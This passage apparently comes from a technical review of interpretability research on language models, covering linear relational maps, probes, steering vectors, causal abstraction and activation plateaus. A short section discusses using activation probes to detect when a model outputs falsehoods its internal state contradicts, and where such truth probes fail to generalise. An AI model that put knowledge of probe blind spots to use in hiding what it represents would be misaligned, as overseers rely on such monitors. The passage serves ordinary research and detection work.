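Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the models' pretraining text. They counted how often each subject and object appeared together in about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo training data, and compared the counts with how often an edit through the linear map changed the model's answer. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

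Edits worked more than 90% of the time when the average number of joint appearances exceeded a threshold of roughly 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training. Below the threshold, a model can answer correctly without a good linear map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked for only 44%. For foods and their countries, edits worked 65% of the time at one point in training, although the model answered only 42% correctly.

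All of this evidence is correlational, and a later study found a weaker link. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B for 28 relations, which ranged from 87.5% for capital cities to 7.5% for people's fathers. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with joint frequency. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Merullo and colleagues measured the success of edits, studied an older model and used a different kind of correlation.

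How strongly the model associates the subject with the answer predicted faithfulness better. Rohweder and colleagues built a version of the Jacobian lens from the prompt "{} is known for", with a country or person in the gap, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. This score did not use the relation, yet it had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. On their account, capitals are linear because the vector for "France" already makes "Paris" prominent, whereas few people are known for their fathers, so a person's vector is less likely to make the father's name prominent. In some of the other models they tested, the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness as well or better, so the explanation needs more support.

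One of their experiments shows that little of a map may be specific to its relation. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the map for capitals got 12 right. It still got 12 capitals right when they replaced its subject term, $\beta W s$, with the one from the map for largest cities, while the constant $b$ alone got none. The subject term seems to supply general facts about the country, and the constant seems to select which one the model outputs.

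Some scores are also artefacts of the test, which checks only the first token of each answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied began with "University", so a map could look faithful without identifying any university. Names cause errors that lower scores. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing.

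### Truth, deception and new settings

Researchers want to use probes to detect when a model outputs something that its own activations contradict. Hernandez and colleagues tried a version of this with their linear maps. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had it complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The map for capitals, applied to the last mention of "England", ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. When the prompt instead included an instruction to repeat the falsehood exactly, the model gave the true answer 3% of the time, while the map ranked it first in 63% of cases and among the top three in 78%.

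The maps were built from ordinary prompts but also worked in a setting where the model's output was nearly always false. However, they recover particular facts about a subject rather than detect falsehood in general, so they would not help assess a claim about a relation for which nobody had built a map.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear function of a text's activations could reproduce a model's own answers to questions about the text. For questions about truth, the fit was best in the middle layers, and rewording the question had only a slight effect. However, rewording a question is a milder test than switching to a new subject or putting the model under pressure to mislead.

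A truth probe can fail in a new setting even if the model encodes truth linearly. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream, $t$, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another, $c$, is +1 for common phrasing and −1 for unusual phrasing. If every true statement in the training set has common phrasing and every false one has unusual phrasing, a probe that reads only $c$ scores 100%. On a new set where the pattern is reversed, it scores 0%. Truth is encoded linearly in both sets, but $t$ and $c$ are equal on every training example, so a probe can fit the training data equally well with either.

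To tell the two problems apart, researchers can train a new linear probe on both settings together and test it on fresh examples from each. In the example above, the new probe would find $t$ and succeed. It would fail if the direction for truth in plain statements were the opposite of the direction in negated ones, even though a separate probe for each kind of statement worked perfectly. In that case, the model would not represent "this statement is true" linearly across the two settings. As in the Othello example, the model might be storing a different feature, which here would be whether the fact itself holds, regardless of the "not".

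A probe can also transfer simply because the answer is evident from the text itself. For example, simple word counts detected unacknowledged hints nearly as well as the Jacobian lens did.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers often respond to doubts about probes by relying on interventions instead. Causal abstraction formalizes this approach as a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two give the same output. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them.

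Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them isn't restricted to be linear. A test that allows any map therefore can't be evidence for one algorithm over another.

An intervention that uses a nonlinear map can succeed on a variable at a layer where the network hasn't computed it. For example, the stream at one layer might hold only $x$ and $y$, each +1 or −1, with later layers computing whether they match. The product $xy$ is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The map from $(x, y)$ to $(xy, y)$ is reversible on the four possible states, so one can treat $xy$ as a variable of the network. If $x$ and $y$ are both 1, changing the product to −1 while keeping $y$ at 1 and then converting back gives (−1, 1), and the network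 outputs disagreement. The same intervention works from all four states. A linear map would fail because no direction in the stream corresponds to agreement.

The same thing may have happened with Othello. Li and colleagues had edited the board by adjusting the activations until their nonlinear probe's output changed to a different colour. By Nanda and colleagues' measure, these edits left an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 0.10 for adding "mine" and "yours" directions. The interventions supported both descriptions of the board about equally, so the case for the linear one rests mostly on its simplicity.

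The map therefore needs some restriction, and the dilemma is that causal abstraction does not determine which one. A more complex map will usually fit better, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit.

### A finding or a rule of method

Researchers who allow only linear probes can't treat each successful probe as evidence that models tend to encode features linearly, because they haven't tested the alternatives. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work that used a linear probe to recover the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers who did that work chose a linear probe to keep it from learning to parse sentences itself, and they didn't claim that models in general store features linearly.

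The architecture gives this rule some justification. Every neuron and attention head begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so the next layer can use a linearly readable feature immediately. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why linear features emerge. But the next layer also contains an MLP, which could compute agreement from $x$ and $y$ as easily as a nonlinear probe can, so the same argument would also justify using a small MLP probe.

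Fixing the probe's target also reduces the researcher's freedom. *All or None* (2024), the source of the "all-or-none" theorem, defines linear probing in terms of the model's own predictions. For a question such as "Is the text written in English?", the probe has to match the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". The researcher then can't rescue a failed probe by relabelling the data, but can still choose the question.

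Assuming linearity as a rule of method can still produce findings, because a linear probe for a stated feature can fail. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one on the same labels, with controls for both, helps show whether a linear description is enough. For parts of speech in ELMo, a large MLP probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a linear one, which is good evidence that a linear description is enough for that feature. For colours in Othello, the gap was about 24 points. This gap reflected how the model stores colour, even though it disappeared when researchers probed for a different feature.

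## Steering vectors

Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to test whether a direction affects the model's output, which a linear probe alone can't show. Nanda and colleagues ran this test on the Othello model. Most steering research concerns broader properties of text, such as sentiment, style, or a chatbot's persona.

### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages this difference over hundreds of prompt pairs to get a less noisy estimate.

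Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example of a training pair for impatience. The prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The model reads both copies, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer letter in each, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for pair $i$. The steering vector is the average difference:

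$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big)$$

Subtraction largely cancels whatever the two copies have in common, and averaging reduces the effect of details specific to one question. In most of the 36 datasets Braun used, about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector.

To steer the model, researchers add $\lambda s$ to the residual stream at the same layer, where $\lambda$ is the strength. When $\lambda = 1$, this moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add the vector only at the last token, whereas Rimsky and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt.

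Steering usually works best in middle layers. Braun reports a finding by Rimsky and colleagues that a vector loses much of its effect when moved far from its original layer, as expected if only nearby layers share coordinates. The best layer also depends on the property being steered. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) changed a model's output language most easily in early layers and the length of its answers most easily in middle layers. Language steering had almost no effect at any strength in the latest layer they tested. However, they had scaled all vectors to the same magnitude, and the original vectors grow sharply with depth, so the steering may have been too weak in that layer.

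Researchers usually choose a steering vector's strength by trial and error. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried two layers and a range of strengths for each of 36 writing styles. They kept the setting that expressed each style most strongly while the text still scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

### What linearity would predict

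Let $r(x)$ be the log-odds of the impatient answer on input $x$, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the patient answer. If the rest of the network were linear, steering would give

$$r(x, \lambda) = r(x) + \lambda\,(g \cdot s),$$

where $g$ is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on $x$. Doubling the strength would then double the shift, and the same vector would shift every input equally. A second vector $t$ with strength $\mu$ would add $\mu\,(g \cdot t)$, whatever the first one did. Additive writes guarantee none of this because, as Hewitt emphasizes, an added vector changes every later write.

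The predictions concern log-odds because a probability can't keep rising in proportion to strength. If the log-odds start at −4 and rise by 2 per unit of strength, the probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Linearity therefore predicts an S-shaped curve of probability against strength.

### How the effect depends on strength

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a persona, such as one who believes that life has no meaning. Some prompts also contained up to 128 example answers in that persona. The fitted formula was

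$$\text{log-odds} = a\lambda + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the exponent makes each further example count for less. For strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

This is good evidence for proportional effects, within limits. The formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, and broke down beyond that. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions, which can follow a smooth line even if the results for individual questions don't. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

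Individual words can behave less simply than the log-odds of a persona. Suppose the logit of "the" stays at 4, the logit of "happy" is $2 + 2\lambda$, and the logit of "joyful" is $-2 + 3\lambda$.

| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | less than 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

As steering strength increases, a word such as "happy" can become more likely and then less likely, even when every logit is exactly linear in the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most words follow this pattern in a simplified model with linear logits, and observed it in real language models. So when strong steering makes a model repeat a few words, that alone doesn't show that the network is nonlinear.

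They also derived how much steering worsens the model's general predictions. For small strengths, the loss rises by half of $\lambda^2$ times the variance of the logit shifts, averaged over contexts, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. There is no term proportional to $\lambda$ because the simplified model starts from perfect predictions, where the loss is at its minimum. In all the real models they tested, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths.

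Normalization explains the levelling off. Adding (100, 0) to a stream of (3, 4) gives (1.41, 0.05) after RMSNorm, and adding it to (−2, 7) gives (1.41, 0.10). The results are nearly equal even though the original streams were very different. Later sublayers read only normalized vectors, so their writes stay bounded as the added vector grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large steering strength, the output depends only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" most likely. Linear propagation must therefore fail at some strength in any transformer with normalization.

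Fluency breaks down well before that limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had another model judge whether the text expressed a concept. The resulting curves against steering strength were mostly S-shaped, but at some strengths punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. They also cite work by Stickland and others, who found that strong steering harmed performance about as much as halving the compute used for pretraining.

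More complicated behaviours respond to steering strength in more complicated ways. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits. The effects of vectors for autonomy and deference grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. A vector for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at intermediate strengths, but at high strengths the model settled into a different, stable behaviour. Vectors for persistence and attitude to risk only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, without replacing it with another action.

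The accuracy of a linear probe did not predict which vectors would steer the model as intended. The probe for attitude to risk had an R² of 0.80 and the one for deference had 0.74, but only the deference vector worked.

### The same vector on different inputs

An average effect can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. If a vector raises the log-odds by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers them by 1.5 on the other 40%, the average effect is +1.2.

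Tan and colleagues were the first to report this variation in detail. They tested 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steeply the log-odds rose with strength on each input. In many datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. Sometimes the effects formed two separate clusters, as in the dataset on impatience.

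The format of the questions caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters A and B to the answers at random, so the vectors shouldn't have favoured either letter. Yet some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. If $g \cdot s$ were the same for every input, the letter would make no difference. In some datasets, the letter or the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

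The vectors transferred better to new instructions. Tan and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then compared each vector's effect with and without that text. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the effects were smaller on average with the added text. Transfer tended to be better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts, which is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

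Tan and colleagues point out that when a steering vector works on inputs like those used to build it, this shows only local linearity, which is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the same direction should work across contexts, so testing it requires inputs from new contexts.

### What predicts unreliable steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes of unreliability in the activations, and Braun's master's thesis, quoted above, extends the work. Both studies used Llama 2 7B Chat, 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind, and vectors built from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Each vector was tested on 500 new questions. Between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt, and the share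 ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. No type of prompt was clearly best, so better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first was how closely the individual differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ agreed in direction with their average, the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least. So even in the most steerable datasets, the vector is only a rough summary of the individual pairs.

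The second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this as the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Both predictors correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when the model's representation of a behaviour is too nonlinear for one direction to approximate. That is plausible, but the differences could also agree poorly because each contains the same useful direction plus a lot of unrelated variation. Averaging them would then recover the useful direction, but the resulting vector would be short and have a weak effect at a fixed strength of 1. A short vector can't explain why so many inputs move the wrong way, so the effect must still depend on the context.

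Braun also found directions that completely separated the positive and negative examples, even in datasets where steering worked badly. This does not show that a better steering direction exists, because Braun fitted and tested these directions on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative activations explained only 0.2% of the variance in steering success. Unlike Braun's measure, this distance does not account for the spread within each group, so the two results are compatible.

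### Style, task and persona

Many of these tests used one-letter or one-word answers. In free text, Subbiah and colleagues found that some writing styles were much easier to produce than others in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest in both models, while rhymes, screenplays and third-person narration were among the hardest. They observe that the easy styles affect the whole text, whereas a rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line. A constant vector pushes in the same direction at every token, so it can't time its effect to where a rhyme is needed.

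The styles often didn't carry over from short questions to emails and summaries. Second-person narration and headings became much weaker, while the style of a tweet became stronger. The comparison is imprecise because the two settings used different judges and scoring scales.

A description in the prompt can also override a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a vector for extraversion changed which of two statements the model chose, and the effect grew steadily with steering strength. But when the prompt described an extroverted character, steering had no visible effect. This could still be consistent with linearity. If the prompt raises the log-odds of one statement to 8 and steering lowers them by 3, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, so the model's choices would hardly change. Bigelow and colleagues saw a similar ceiling when the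 prompt contained many examples. Measuring log-odds instead of choices would show whether the vector still had an effect.

### Adding two vectors

Two steering vectors can interfere even in a perfectly linear model if they aren't orthogonal. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45 at one layer, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had 0.46. If both vectors in a pair have length 1, their sum has a component of 0.55 along each vector for the first pair and 1.46 for the second, so vector addition alone weakens the first pair and amplifies the second. An experiment has to account for this interference to show that the model itself fails to add the effects.

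Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining the steering vectors for two styles. The first removed the overlap between the vectors when both belonged to the same layer. The second added each vector at a different layer, and the third averaged the tuned vectors if they shared a layer. The fourth scaled all vectors to the same length before averaging them. The table shows how much the expression of a style changed, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with steering for one style at a time. It also shows the coherence of the resulting text.

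| Method | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned average | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Averaging weakens each vector's push, so linearity predicts some loss in the last three rows. The first two rows are stronger evidence against simple addition, because both vectors keep their full strength there, apart from any overlap removed. But Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to the greatest strength that kept the text coherent, so adding a second one probably took the residual stream past that limit. The experiment doesn't show whether the effects of two weaker vectors would add.

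With four styles at once, most methods produced no measurable trace of the requested styles. When the vectors had equal lengths, coherence improved as more of them were averaged, probably because each vector then had a smaller weight and the average of several nearly perpendicular vectors is shorter than any one of them.

Kang and colleagues combined a vector for another language with one for conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best. This sometimes worked, but results varied widely between languages, and on average it generally did worse than asking the model for a brief answer in the language. They suggest that vectors combine more reliably when they are closer to perpendicular, and note that the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly in late layers. However, they added the vectors in early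 and middle layers, where the overlap was close to zero, so this explanation is uncertain.

The best evidence for addition comes from combining a steering vector with a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula in which steering strength and the examples in the prompt contribute separate terms to the log-odds of a persona's answers. The formula predicts how many examples the model needs at each strength before it prefers those answers. The predicted and actual numbers had a correlation of 0.97.

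### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt also changes the residual stream, but its effect can vary across tokens and layers. If a prompt works better than a steering vector, the constant vector probably misses part of what the model can do with the same request. An example is the comparison between steering a model toward brief answers in another language and instructing it to give them.

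Steering may allow finer control in other cases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) studied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. Each unit of steering raised a relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points. An equivalent step in prompts raised it by 0.78 points for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the steered model was Llama, so the difference could come from the models instead of the methods.

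The same experiments tested whether people could override the chatbot's assigned behaviour. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while prompted models' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points. In the extraversion experiment, by contrast, a character description overrode the vector. Whether a prompt or a vector has the stronger effect evidently depends on the trait, the strengths and the wording.

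Comparisons on larger benchmarks have focused on where the direction comes from. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steered better than directions from sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute how general that result is in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and name the autoencoder's features, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. Poor steering can therefore result from choosing the wrong direction or mislabelling it, even when the autoencoder has learned a useful one.

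### From a working vector to a claim about the model

Successful steering shows that a direction has a causal effect over some range of strengths and inputs, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Suppose later layers read sentiment only from the first coordinate of the residual stream, $x$. Adding (1, 5) raises $x$ by 1, just as adding (1, 0) does, even though the two vectors are 79° apart. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from different types of prompt for the same behaviour worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Similarly, each of these vectors may contain some of what later layers read and much that they don't.

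The model may also represent the same property in several ways, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to do with the language of a passage. Other features lie along curves, so moving the residual stream in a straight line soon takes it away from its normal values.

Knowing which later computations use a direction helps to show what it does. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compared two features that both seemed to represent green. The features became active on similar text and promoted similar words. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

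The effective feature fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feature fed into features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections could predict which feature would steer the model's answer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features using different information about them. In the table, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5.

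| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were therefore little better than guessing for identifying the feature that mattered. Connections helped a little, but ten groups are too few to estimate precisely how much, and the researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart.

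These experiments also come closer than ordinary steering to testing what the model uses. They inhibit an active feature to see whether the current answer depends on it, rather than adding a vector to see what the model can be made to do. The model's answer about the colour of grass depended on one of the green features, though others may have contributed.

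## How models respond to small and combined changes

A model can pass most steering tests without responding linearly. Researchers test linear propagation more directly by changing an activation by a known amount and measuring how much the output changes.

### From one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the residual stream of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token, and moved one vector to the other in a straight line. With $A$ and $B$ for the two vectors and $F$ for the rest of the model, they measured

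$$d(\alpha) = \big\| F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big) \big\|$$

at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $F$ were linear or affine, $d(\alpha)$ would be a straight line. Normalization alone would bend it only slightly. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, normalizing the mixture gives 23% of the full distance at $\alpha = 0.25$, 54% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.75.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2 0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus. For prompts that Janiak and colleagues considered similar, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

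Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, so they respond almost linearly before training. The jump sharpened as training went on, making the response less linear, and it was sharper in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

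They also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their evidence for this is weaker. A short step along any smooth curve looks straight, so similar prompts could give straight lines even without regions. When they sorted pairs by the steepness of the curve, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently shared their last token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated. After a single layer, the residual stream at the last position probably still depends mostly on that token, so the regions may separate words rather than meanings. When they made the change after the seventh layer of Qwen2 1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

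### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect through the layers of GPT-2 Large. The jump became sharper as more layers separated the change from the measurement, and early layers sharpened it somewhat more than late ones.

Mild curvature in each layer is enough to produce a switch-like response across several layers. Suppose each layer turns a position $x$ between the two prompts into $3x^2 - 2x^3$, a gentle S-curve. A starting point of 0.3 becomes 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. A linear map could fit any one of these layers fairly well, but the three together come much closer to a switch. A network can therefore be strongly nonlinear even when each layer has a high linearity score.

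Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the source of the plateaus by holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over the path. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues had retrained without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves as the original. MLPs can evidently produce plateaus without LayerNorm, though LayerNorm might still contribute to them in the original model.

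### Real and synthetic activations

Researchers first became interested in plateaus as a possible sign of error correction, which the theory of computation in superposition requires. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took early activations of GPT-2 Small on real text and rotated them in random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They found no such plateau around random vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

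A reader of the report objected that superposition isn't needed to explain this, because any model that predicts text well has to ignore small, irrelevant variations in its input, which should make real activations robust. Heimersheim accepted that the result doesn't single out one theory, but maintained that some kind of error correction is still needed.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline for perturbations that might explain much of the difference.

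If an activation is a sum of feature directions, researchers should be able to build a realistic one by adding such directions together. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), using directions from a sparse autoencoder. They moved 1,000 real activations, typically with a length of about 56, towards each of several kinds of target and recorded where the model's output changed fastest.

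| Target | Average distance at the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, with matching strengths, angles and frequencies of use | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, with matching strengths and frequencies only | 24.8 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 26.2 |

Correcting the angles between directions made the synthetic targets behave much more like real ones. The cruder synthetic targets also lay farther from the starting points, which explains part of the difference between the two synthetic kinds.

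The resemblance disappeared when the synthetic activations were the starting points. The plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real activations, and tests indicated that the autoencoder's reconstruction error contributed little to the difference. Real activations therefore have some structure that the synthetic ones lack. This could be dependence between features, which linear encoding permits, or something that no sum of fixed directions captures.

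### Single directions and mixtures

A model could be robust to random noise without protecting particular features. If error correction works feature by feature, a change along one feature should overcome it more easily than an equally large change spread over two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya and Yi families.

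They rotated the stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction $\hat d$, keeping its length constant:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\,\|a\|\,\hat d ,$$

where $\hat d$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $a$. They then measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less effective direction could cause.

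For concept directions they used steering vectors built from contrasting prompts. Their 33 concepts included gender, wealth, verb tense, natural languages and programming languages. For each pair they also rotated the stream towards many mixtures of the two directions. If $x$ and $y$ are the parts of a push along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the pushes needed along each direction alone, they fitted

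$$\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^{p} = 1 .$$

With $p = 2$ the curve is an ellipse, which becomes a circle after rescaling, so a mixture of the two directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. For larger $p$ the rescaled curve is closer to a square, and an equal mixture has to go farther by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. That is about 5% farther for $p = 2.3$, 12% for $p = 3$ and at most 41% for any $p$.

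With an exponent of 2, the response also can't favour more directions than the stream has dimensions. It depends on a quadratic form, a sum of squared readings along directions, which one can rewrite with at most $d$ perpendicular directions, where $d$ is the width of the stream, however many features go into it. Under superposition there are more than $d$ features, so many of them would get no special treatment. Sums of higher powers don't reduce to $d$ directions in this way.

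The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| Directions found by maximizing the effect downstream | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Average differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 |

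The random pairings are the most demanding control, because they come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. For concept directions, $p$ stayed above 2 in all six models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold and the distance measure. When they gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. Oddly, Gemma shows the effect here but was the exception for Janiak and colleagues, though the two experiments perturbed the stream differently.

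The evidence is statistical, because an individual pair of directions can have $p$ above 2 even in a linear network. This happens when the two directions' effects on the output partly oppose each other, which weakens their mixtures. Opposition equivalent to a cosine similarity of −0.09 would make an equal mixture look like $p = 2.3$. This could explain the results only if concept directions systematically opposed each other and the controls did not. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this explanation. Linear opposition would then push $p$ below 2, while feature-specific correction would keep it above 2.

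True features may have larger exponents than these approximations. In a small artificial network that removes noise from known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true features. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those of the concepts in language models. But the network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so these results are better evidence for the method than for the exact numbers.

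They acknowledge other explanations, such as that a model might pull any unusual activation back towards the region occupied by activations from real text, without treating features separately. Preliminary attempts to find features by searching for the largest $p$ also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. A $p$ above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Self-repair

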